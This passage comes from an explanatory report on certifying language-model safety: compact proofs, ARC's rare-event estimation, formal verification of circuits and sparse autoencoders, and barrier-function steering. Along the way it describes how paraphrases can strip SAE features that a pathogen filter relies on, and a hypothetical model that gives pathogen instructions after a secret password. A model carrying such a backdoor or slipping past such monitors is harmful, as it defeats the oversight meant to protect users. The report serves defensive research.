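The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%, compared with the networks' true accuracy of 99.92%. This gap matters for safety because the proof allows for failures on 4.7% of inputs, about 59 times the true rate of 0.08%. A developer who wanted to prove that a model gives instructions in response to at most 1 in 1,000 pathogen requests would need a much tighter proof, for a much larger model. If only the average failure rate matters, testing a few thousand random inputs would give a tighter bound, though with a stated confidence instead of certainty.

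The sub-cubic proofs save work by using the fact that attention grows rapidly with the size of a number. A number 3 below the largest gets only about a fortieth of the attention the largest gets. With equal attention, it could typically raise a wrong answer's score by about 43 points, so with a fortieth it can add only about 1. Copying the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points, so the program doesn't need to check exactly what the smaller number is. A number just 1 below the largest could add about 13 points, more than the lead. The program hasn't computed enough detail to rule this out, so it counts the model's answer on such an input as wrong.

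The quadratic proofs also avoid multiplying out the matrices that determine the attention scores. In a network this small, that reduces the proved accuracy by more than half and saves hardly any operations, though the saving would matter in larger networks.

The bound also depends on how the proof is constructed. Suppose one part of the network adds y points to the right answer's lead and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. Bounding the parts separately gives a worst case of −10, although they always cancel. This is the same problem that made intervals fail on x − x. Gross and colleagues reduced it by moving the shared part into a single term before taking the worst case, which raised the sub-cubic proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. A certifier therefore can't conclude from a weak bound that the explanation is poor, since a better proof based on the same explanation might double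 the bound.

### The bound as a grade for the explanation

According to the explanation, the attention score depends on the number receiving attention, not on the last number in the input. If this were exactly true, the 64 × 64 table of attention scores would follow a single pattern (it would have rank one). In the trained networks, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next.

This ratio varies between networks. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same type, those for networks closer to the ideal pattern tended to give tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for one strategy, where the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. In the versions with longer inputs or more tokens, it accounted for between 22% and 42%. More faithful explanations seem to give better bounds, but the link is not strong. The trend reverses when all types of proof are compared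 together, because the proofs that rely most on understanding the mechanism are also the shortest and lose the most tightness.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. The tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. This grade has an advantage over the faithfulness scores that sometimes ranked the worse circuit higher, because agreeing with the network on a sample does not improve an explanation's grade. The proof must also cover inputs outside the sample.

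Follow-up work has applied the method to other arithmetic tasks. Wu and others (2024) used it on networks that compute group operations, in which a fixed rule combines two elements of a finite set. Yip and others studied modular addition in networks with an MLP, which the original network lacked. Every input in these tasks has an exact right answer, unlike a request to a chatbot.

### Errors that add up

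Suppose a proof leaves out 10,000 small terms, each of which is either +1 or −1. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 = 100. If all the signs are the same, the total is 10,000. The proof has to allow for 10,000 unless someone can show that the signs are never all the same. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless error and consider it a key obstacle to the approach.

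The researchers had to account for noise even in their one-layer network. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. After they removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. But computing that product takes time that a shorter proof is meant to save, so they looked for ways to bound its effect without multiplying the matrices.

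| How the program bounds the effect of the remainders | Largest effect allowed for |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Row by row, with some matrices multiplied first | 5.7 |
| Row by row, with no matrices multiplied | 97 |
| Overall size of each matrix, multiplied together | 2,732 |

All of these bounds are correct, but increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by only about 7 on the same scale. With an allowance of 97, the program can't prove that 50 gets more attention than 40. With an allowance of 2,732, it can't even prove that 63 gets more than 0. For this network, switching from the second method in the table to the third lowered one proof's bound from 63.5% to 29.3%.

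In a deeper network, the bounds for each layer would be computed from the loose bounds for the layer before. The second method overestimates the effect by a factor of about 3. If that happened at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and the factors multiplied, the final bound would be too loose by a factor of about 530,000.

Gross and colleagues describe the difficulties of their proofs as difficulties in understanding networks, which suggests that better interpretability would lead to better bounds. But they suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand for why random errors don't build up. If so, someone could understand everything worth understanding about a network and still be unable to write a compact proof. They suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case.

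### Presuming independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, has studied the typical case since 2022. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu study what they call heuristic arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives the basic rule, which is to presume that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary.

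For the 10,000 errors, the rule gives a total with a typical size of about 100. This estimate doesn't require a proof that the signs are unrelated, but it has to change if someone later points out that many of the errors have a common cause. Mathematicians already reason this way about questions they can't settle. Terence Tao, for example, has used such an argument to support the ABC conjecture in number theory. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted to make the reasoning precise enough for a program to carry out, but they left the general problem open.

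ARC mainly wants to use this approach to estimate how often a model does something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure this directly, but only about 3 million to measure the three conditions separately.

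The explanations ARC has in mind are meant to help an algorithm make the estimate, not to be read by people, so one could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure rather than generalise from examples. For example, if it started with only the expectation that the average output is 0, and was then given 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs, each with an output of 1, it would estimate the average at 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampling method would estimate it at 1.

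ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that lets such an algorithm match the accuracy of random sampling in about the same running time, and calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC hopes that an algorithm that always matches sampling would far outperform it on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

### Rare outputs and the latest results

ARC's researchers first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small transformers with one to four layers. According to *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling. But the team then turned to simpler networks for which it could develop a theory.

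Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, report results for MLPs that have random weights and have not been trained. The aim is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs come from a normal distribution. For a single ReLU neuron with a standard normal input, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so there is no need to run the neuron on any inputs. The algorithm extends this idea to whole layers:

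1. Start with the mean and covariances of the inputs.
2. Calculate how the first layer's weights and ReLUs change them.
3. Keep track of some further statistics, called higher-order cumulants, that measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.
4. Repeat this for each layer and read off the mean of the output.

Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer. For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, and they tested ReLU experimentally. With 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons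 count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms are often slower in actual running time.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers changed the last step of the network so that it output 1 only if a value exceeded 3. They gave the algorithm about as many operations as it takes to run the network on 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million, the algorithm's typical error was still under 30%.

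None of this applies to trained networks yet. Random weights keep the activations close to a normal distribution, so a few low-order statistics are enough. Training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and ARC suspects that the algorithm would need extra "advice" about which ones to track, updated at every training step. ARC calls the results for random networks the base case of an induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. By 2025 it had made progress on networks with a single hidden layer and a trained output layer, but had not solved that case. The inputs must also come from a distribution with a known formula, and requests to a chatbot do not.

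In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The riskier of its two main bets is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training, and the director thinks this bet is more likely to fail than succeed.

### What is lost when a proof becomes an estimate

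A compact proof can give a weak bound, but it never overstates the network's accuracy, whereas a heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction. Small errors in its assumptions can make the estimate badly wrong. If each pair of the 10,000 errors had a correlation of 0.01, the typical total would be about 1,000, instead of the 100 expected if they were independent. In ARC's example, if the three conditions had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

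The theorem of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues bounds the average error over many networks with randomly chosen weights. It doesn't solve this problem for a certifier, because a certificate is about one network, which training has selected. ARC's plan would strengthen that selection by training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. This training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including one that only exploits a mistake in the estimator. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate under such training, and nobody has built one.

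A certifier would also have to trust the explanation. ARC does not require the estimator to check that its explanation is true, because the algorithm that produces the explanation would follow the whole of training and be accurate on average. But a certifier who receives the explanation from the developer may not want to rely on that. ARC says that a version with checkable explanations would need to run longer by a factor equal to the number of parameters, or a billion times longer for a model with a billion parameters, and it does not expect this to be feasible.

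Unlike a heuristic estimate, a run of random tests without a failure bounds the failure rate at a stated confidence, whatever is happening inside the network. A reviewer could compare the estimator with sampling on events that happen once in 1,000 inputs, and good agreement would be evidence for the estimator. For events that happen once in a billion inputs, the reviewer would have to assume that the agreement continues.

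Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution of inputs it assumes. Suppose a model gives pathogen instructions only after a secret password of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability that 20 random tokens match the password is about 10⁻⁹⁴. That estimate would be correct for random inputs, but anyone who knew the password could still get the instructions.

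## Proving that an explanation matches the model over a set of inputs

A compact proof uses an explanation to bound how well a model performs. A verifier can also check the explanation itself by trying to prove that its output nearly matches the model's on every input in a stated set. In 2026, two research groups obtained such proofs, one for circuits in small image networks and the other for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders in language models.

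### Joining a circuit to its model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit input-robust if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

Here f_G is the full model and f_C is the circuit, with every component outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero. Z is a set of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs, and δ is the tolerance.

In the earlier network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), an analyst might claim that the first neuron is the whole circuit and set the second to zero, so that the circuit outputs x. The circuit and the model agree exactly at x = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. At x = 1.1, the circuit outputs 1.1 and the model outputs 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the circuit passes on all three samples but is not input-robust for x between 0.7 and 1.1.

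Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore use what they call a siamese encoding, a combined network in which the model and a copy of the circuit receive the same input, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. Sharing the input keeps the bounds tight. In the example, the circuit's output lies between 0.7 and 1.1 and the model's between 0.7 and 1, so a verifier that treated them separately would have to allow for a difference of up to 0.4. In the combined network, the two copies of ReLU(x) cancel, leaving ReLU(x − 1), which is never more than 0.1.

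A circuit running on a fixed input x is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of the model's output on x when the components outside the circuit take any values that they have on some input in Z. In the example with x = 0.9, the second neuron takes values from 0 to 0.1 on inputs from 0.7 to 1.1, so the patched circuit outputs between 0.8 and 0.9, compared with the model's 0.9. To verify this property, Hadad and colleagues run a full copy of the model on a second input and wire its activations into the circuit. The verifier then varies the second input. The proof covers a whole range of replacement values, so the analyst no longer has to choose between zeros, averages and samples.

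### Four kinds of minimality

Agreement alone doesn't make a useful explanation, since the whole model agrees perfectly with itself. Researchers therefore look for small circuits, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR (⊕) of all six values. Two equal values cancel under XOR, so the network always outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

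| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

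The whole network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ changes nothing. The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the first five components, but these are also locally minimal. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ fails the stricter tests because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, so an analyst could remove both.

The usual search method is greedy. It starts with the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and keeps a removal only if the circuit is still faithful. In this example, it removes v₆ and then gets stuck with five components, even though v₁ alone would be enough, and running it again doesn't help.

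The greedy search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. On its own, v₁ gives the right output, but v₁ and v₂ together compute x₁ ⊕ x₂. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if a faithful circuit stays faithful whatever one adds to it. With a monotonic test, the greedy search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, the search would at some point have tried to remove a component of the final circuit that the smaller one lacks. The remaining components would still have included the smaller circuit, so they would have been faithful too, and the search would have removed that component.

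Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it checks input- and patching-robustness together and meets two further conditions. First, the inputs that supply the replacement values must include all the inputs on which the circuit has to match the model. Second, whenever one input produces certain activations in one part of the network and another input produces certain activations in another part, some single input must produce both. The network with two neurons fails the second condition because its first neuron has the value 0.7 at x = 0.7 and its second has the value 0.1 at x = 1.1, but no x produces both. Ordinary networks, whose neurons share inputs, will usually fail it too. The proof that the circuit agrees with the model still holds in that case, but the circuit is no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

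When the test is monotonic, a verifier can also establish a minimum size for faithful circuits. Suppose that removing component a breaks the model, and so does removing b and c together. Every faithful circuit must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. In experiments on a digit classifier, researchers collected groups of up to three components whose removal breaks the model, then computed the smallest set that includes a member of each group. The size of that set is a lower bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. The search took thousands of verifier calls per image.

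Even the strictest of these guarantees doesn't establish how the model works. In the XOR example, the subset-minimal circuits are v₁ and four pairs, such as v₂ with v₄. The circuit v₁ suggests that the model reads x₂ directly, while the pairs suggest that it computes x₂ from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. A verifier would certify all five. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that proof-based methods certify behaviour but do not supply a unique true circuit.

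### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of the greedy search on four networks. The ordinary version tested each removal on three images of the same class. The certified version removed a component only if α,β-CROWN could prove that the circuit would stay within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhoods of those images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the ordinary circuits. For each network, they repeated this at least 100 times with different images.

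| Network | Components | Ordinary circuits that passed | Average size, ordinary | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 34 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

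All the certified circuits passed because the search guarantees it. The more informative results are how often the ordinary circuits failed and how few extra components were needed to fix them. On the digit network, a certified circuit had about four neurons that the ordinary one lacked, and it left out fewer than one of the ordinary circuit's neurons on average. The certified search took longer than the ordinary search, which finished in less than half a second. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of checks on ordinary circuits that timed out.

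The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages as replacement values passed the patching test, and certifying a circuit took up to 90 minutes. These percentages are less reliable because 31% of the checks on the CIFAR-10 network timed out.

These guarantees are stronger than the one from Anani and colleagues, which covers changes to the analyst's examples but not whether the circuit agrees with the model. They still depend heavily on the tolerance and the size of the neighbourhoods.

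In the main experiments on the three classifiers, the tolerance applied only to the correct class's score, and it was 5 for traffic signs and 2 for the other two. A change of 2 in one score multiplies that class's odds against any other by about 7, and a change of 5 by about 150. A certified circuit can therefore pick a different class than the model does. When the researchers instead required digit circuits to keep the correct class ahead of the runner-up by half the model's original margin, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed, compared with 19.2% before. So part of the difference between the two kinds of circuit comes from the choice of score.

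Larger neighbourhoods produce larger circuits, and a circuit that contains nearly the whole model explains very little, even though it is easy to trust. The main experiment on digits let each pixel value change by up to 0.01. With changes of up to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits passed, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons. On the taxiing network, doubling the neighbourhood to 0.01 produced certified circuits with an average of 7.9 of the 8 components.

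The patching guarantee has the opposite problem. It is too easy to meet when the neighbourhood is small, because the replacement values come from images almost identical to the original and carry almost the same information. If the neighbourhood shrank to a single image, the replacement values would equal the original ones, and even a circuit with no components would pass. In one run on the digit network, which the researchers left out of the results, the search removed every component and the test still held. A patching-robust circuit may therefore miss an alternative route to the same behaviour. Causal scrubbing is a harder test in this respect, because it takes replacement values from quite different inputs.

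All four networks are tiny compared with a language model. The greedy search needs one verifier call per component, which would be 144 calls for GPT-2 Small's attention heads, but current verifiers can't handle even one such call on the full model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks circuits in small transformers against symbolic programs. A solver either proves that the circuit and the program make the same decision on every input in a declared domain or returns a counterexample. Circuits found by discovery methods did not lead to such proofs, so the researchers built circuits they could verify.

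### δ-equivalence

For language models, Ladner and Althoff verify a smaller claim, about one layer at a time. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if, for every activation a in H, no entry of

a − SAE(a)

is larger than δ in absolute value. For a transcoder, the difference is MLP(a) − TC(a), because a transcoder imitates the output of an MLP layer. The verifier works on a difference network, which sends the same activation through both paths and subtracts the results. This is the same idea as the siamese encoding.

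A binary search finds the smallest δ that the verifier can prove. An attack searches for an activation with a large difference, and δ cannot be smaller than the largest difference it finds. The true value lies between these two bounds.

GPT-2's activations have 768 entries, while the SAE has 24,576 features, so following each feature separately would take a lot of memory. But an SAE has only one nonlinear layer, and the verifier encloses each feature's response with a straight line plus an error term, so it can multiply the SAE's two large matrices in advance into a single 768-by-768 matrix. Checking one sentence at one layer typically took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

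The set H is meant to contain every activation that a rewording could produce. Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia, chose one word with many meanings in each sentence, and paraphrased the text before it. They recorded the model's activation at the chosen word for every version. H is the smallest box that contains all these activations.

As with the safeNLP boxes, a proof for H covers every paraphrase used to build H, but a successful attack may find a point that no sentence produces. For example, if two paraphrases gave the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box would also include (0, 1), even if no sentence produces it.

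### Features that change with a synonym

Before proving anything, Ladner and Althoff attacked the feature lists that an analyst would read. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the attack. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages for the layer where each tool did worst.

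| Model and tool | One synonym | All content words replaced | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means about 2. A better attack could only lower these values. The GPT-2 transcoder kept the most features after one synonym, with 16 or 17 left. Results for the other tools tested, including those for Gemma 3 1B, fall within the same ranges.

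One of their demonstrations is close to the pathogen example. The sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" activates features in Gemma 2 2B that relate to mould, cell biology, biochemical extraction and neurophysiology. The researchers built a box from harmless rewordings, such as "somebody" for "someone", and searched it for a point where these features were weak. At the point they found, all four had dropped out of the top eight, so an auditor relying on the feature list would have seen no biological features. But the researchers searched for an activation rather than a sentence, so the result doesn't show that writing "somebody" would have the same effect.

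Real paraphrases can drop individual features. TopK SAEs are especially prone to this because a small change can push a feature from just above the cutoff to below it, where it counts as completely inactive. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a feature that ranked 128th, the last rank the SAE keeps, on the sentence "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language." On the paraphrase "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers", the feature fell to 155th.

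Whether a lost feature matters depends on how the auditor uses it. A feature at rank 128 probably contributes little to the reconstruction, but if the auditor blocks requests whenever that feature is active, the paraphrase gets through.

### What the verifier proved about GPT-2

At layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical SAE error provably stayed below 1 in every entry of the activation. Rewording a sentence can change the model's own activations by about as much. The error grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth is not just a weakness of the verifier. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, which imitate a computation instead of reproducing their input.

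Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, found the opposite trend in Llama 3 8B, where later layers were easier to certify. They bounded a different quantity, the model's average prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. An error in a late layer passes through fewer further layers, so it has less chance to grow before it reaches the output. δ-equivalence doesn't account for this. Also, δ is an absolute number, and activations in models of this kind tend to get larger with depth, so a fixed δ is a stricter standard in later layers. A reviewer would therefore need to know which kind of error a certificate limits before comparing layers.

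Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a loss that penalises the size of the whole set of possible errors. This made the provable bound about 90% smaller. The average number of active features per input also fell, from 74.4 to 13.9.

The improved bound is still large. For the median sentence in the test set, no entry of the activation varies by more than about 1.4 between paraphrases, but the median bound on the retrained SAE's error was about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. The training also worsens the bound close to the original input. In a separate experiment, with boxes that let each entry vary by only 0.01, training raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

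The verifier can also prove that certain features will stay among the top 20. Suppose a feature's value is at least 3 everywhere in the box. If fewer than 20 other features can reach 3 anywhere in the box, that feature must stay in the top 20. At layer 6, only 2 or 3 of the 20 features passed this test, even with the retrained SAEs. The others may also stay in the top 20, because the test assumes that all competing features could reach their highest values at once.

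A stable feature list would not be enough either. Ladner and Althoff describe an SAE in which the same harmless features are always active, whatever the model does. Its overlap would be 1, so they also require δ-equivalence. But δ-equivalence concerns the reconstruction, not the features' names, so two SAEs trained from different seeds could both pass despite having different features.

### Whether the model is to blame

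A defender of SAEs could reply that the features change because the synonym changes what the model computes, so a faithful explanation has to change too. Ladner and Althoff found that 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases changed GPT-2's most likely next token, and they think it reasonable to attribute the loss of features in their retrained SAEs to the model.

The top prediction changed for 21% of the paraphrases, which makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. That figure comes from real paraphrases, while the overlap figures come from the worst points in a box. The next token is also a crude sign of a changed mechanism, because a tiny change can swap two tokens that are almost equally likely, and a model can produce the same token through a different mechanism. In the other 79% of cases the top prediction stayed the same, so the reply would need further evidence of a change inside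 the model. A more direct test would run the rest of the model from the points where the features changed most and check whether the output changed too.

δ-equivalence is useful here because it compares the SAE with the model at the same activation, so a fragile model can't by itself cause a large gap. The gap was substantial in every model that the researchers tested. At least part of the problem therefore lies with the replacement networks.

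Whether the features or the model is fragile matters less to an auditor who uses features to block pathogen requests. If a rewording removes the features and the model still gives the instructions, the filter has failed. If the rewording also makes the model misunderstand the request, no harm may follow. The published experiments measure features and next tokens, so they can't distinguish these cases.

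### From one layer to a claim about safety

A proof for one layer assumes the activation is inside that layer's box. Ladner and Althoff propose to justify this assumption by chaining the layers. The verifier would start with a set containing all synonym substitutions, compute every output the first block could produce from it, and check that these outputs fit inside the second block's box. If every block passes, the guarantees together apply to the whole model.

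This doesn't work yet because the boxes at layer 6 of GPT-2 are about five times too small, and making them larger quickly weakens the bounds. When the researchers let every entry vary by 0.1, the median bound for a specially trained SAE was 95, and at 0.5 it was 18,102. They suggest using more computation on each block, or retraining parts of the language model to make its outputs less variable.

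If someone overcame these limits and proved close agreement for the whole model, that proof could support a safety claim when combined with a second proof about the circuit. Suppose a positive score means that the model refuses a request. If the circuit's score is always within 2 of the model's, and a verifier proves that the circuit's score is at least 3 on every request in the set, then the model's score is at least 1 on each, so it refuses them all. The second proof is necessary because a circuit could also closely match a model that gives pathogen instructions, and accurately show how it does so.

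The method of Hadad and colleagues proves agreement by analysing the full model together with a copy of the circuit. This is normally harder than analysing the model alone, so a developer who only wants to prove refusal would do better to verify the model directly. Using a circuit makes sense if the same agreement proof can help verify many properties, or if the reviewer needs to know how the model reaches its answer.

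An SAE offers a weaker guarantee, because a small error at one layer doesn't guarantee a small error in the final answer. Ladner and Althoff point out that even a faithful replacement network may lack a feature for the dangerous concept. They hope that if the error stays large despite training, this will reveal that more features are needed.

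## Barrier functions and feedback control applied to activations

The proofs described so far are about whether an unmodified model has some property. Control engineers, by contrast, usually add a controller that monitors a system while it runs and corrects it when it is about to leave a safe region. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes the alignment of language models as a problem of this kind. This approach appeals to certifiers because a short theorem could cover every run, whatever the prompt, without anyone having to analyse the whole network.

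### A language model as a dynamical system

A dynamical system has a state that changes over time according to a rule. A car's state might be its position and speed, which the driver influences through control input from the wheel and pedals. In a language model, the state is usually an activation, and the control input is a vector that the controller adds to it, a technique called activation steering.

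A controller can treat either a model's layers or its tokens as time steps. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses layers. If xₜ is the activation after layer t, the next layer normally computes xₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ₊₁(xₜ), and with a steering vector θₜ it computes ℓₜ₊₁(xₜ + θₜ) instead. Other methods use tokens, so the state is the activation at one fixed layer for each successive token of the answer. *Taming AI Bots* (2023), an early paper on controlling language models, warned that exact solutions would be infeasible for current chatbots without simplifying assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

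### The barrier condition

A barrier function b gives every state h a number, and the safe set consists of the states with b(h) ≥ 0. At each step, the controller enforces

b(hₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) b(hₜ), with γ between 0 and 1.

At each step, b can fall by at most a fraction γ of its current value, so b(hₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) b(hₜ). If b(hₜ) ≥ 0, then (1 − γ) b(hₜ) is also at least 0, because neither factor is negative, and so b(hₜ₊₁) ≥ 0. By induction, a state that starts in the safe set, where b(h) ≥ 0, stays there. Engineers call such a set forward-invariant.

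For example, if b is now 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the next value of b must be at least 0.2. If the system is about to move to a state with b = −0.1, the controller must raise b by 0.3. Suppose b is linear and its gradient, which points in the direction where b rises fastest, has length 2. Moving a distance d along the gradient raises b by 2d, so the smallest sufficient correction has length 0.15. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes the standard safety filter as changing the proposed input as little as possible.

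If the state starts outside the safe set, the condition makes it move closer to the set, but it may never enter. From b = −0.4 with γ = 0.5, for example, the controller has to raise b to at least −0.2 after one step, −0.1 after two and −0.05 after three.

The induction is valid, so any weakness must be in its premises. It assumes that the controller can make the correction, that the next state is the one the controller calculated, and that b is negative on every state that leads to harm.

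### Controlling each layer with a probe

LiSeCo uses linear probes to define the safe set. Cheng and Amo Alonso train a probe at each layer to predict a score for the text, such as its toxicity, and the user chooses a range of acceptable scores. During generation, the controller changes an activation only when its predicted score is outside this range, adding the smallest vector that brings the score back inside. For a single linear score, computing this vector requires only the division in the example above.

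Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, needed or not, and doesn't check the result. Cheng and Amo Alonso reserve the word "control" for methods that guarantee where the activation ends up. They present LiSeCo as a concrete example of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues.

But this guarantee is easy to obtain, because the controller can set an activation to any value. The theorem describes the controller's edit, not the model's response to it. The remaining layers still process the edited activation, and attention can still bring in information from the tokens of the original request. The method links activations to text by assuming that some function maps each layer's activations to the score of the output. Cheng and Amo Alonso call this assumption "rather strict" and give separate conditions under which the guarantee would extend to the text.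 Their evidence about the text comes from experiments on toxicity, sentiment, and switching between English and Spanish.

### Filtering the text

A controller can avoid that gap by using the text as the state. *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applied a barrier filter to the tokens that Llama 3 produces, using a smaller language model, RoBERTa. With b = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, such a filter would reject any next token that lowered the text's score below 0.2. A follow-up, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), emphasises that developers can add the filter to an existing model without fine-tuning it.

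The filter scores the words that the user will read, but it has to do so before the answer is finished. The first half of a sentence about growing bacteria may look the same in a school textbook as in a weapons manual. The filter is also limited to tokens in the vocabulary, so it can reach a point where every sensible continuation scores too low. *RBCBF* proposes returning to an earlier point in the answer and continuing from there, because adversarial prompts can keep driving the model back to the same unsafe response, and correcting the current token then does little to steer it away.

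### BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer, developed by Tran, Verma and colleagues in *Barrier Steering* (2026), is the most extensively tested of these methods. It learns b from examples. Tran and colleagues attacked four language models with prompts for 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard set of tests, and used a classifier to label each response safe or unsafe. They recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token of every response, about 2.75 million activations per model, and gave each activation the label of the whole response it came from.

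Four small neural networks b₁ to b₄ learn from these labels. Training pushes all four to be non-negative on safe activations and at least one to be negative on unsafe ones. The method then merges them into a single barrier:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(Σ exp(−κ bₖ(h)))

B is never larger than the smallest of the four values, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that all of them are non-negative. With κ = 100, B is at most (ln 4)/100, or about 0.014, below the smallest value, so the merging makes the safe set only slightly stricter. The controller then works as follows at each token:

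1. Compute the barriers for the new activation hₜ.
2. If none is negative, leave the activation alone.
3. Otherwise, take the model's own movement hₜ − hₜ₋₁ and find the closest movement u for which ∇B(hₜ)·u + αB(hₜ) ≥ 0.
4. Replace hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u and continue generating.

α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose B is linear, α = 0.1, the previous activation had B = 0.4 and the new one has B = −0.1. The movement between them must raise B by at least 0.01, so the controller replaces the new activation with one where B = 0.41. Now suppose the previous activation had B = −1 and the new one has B = −0.9. The model's own movement raises B by 0.1, more than the required 0.09, so the controller changes nothing even though the activation is well outside the safe set. Tran and colleagues accept that one step need not bring the activation into the set.

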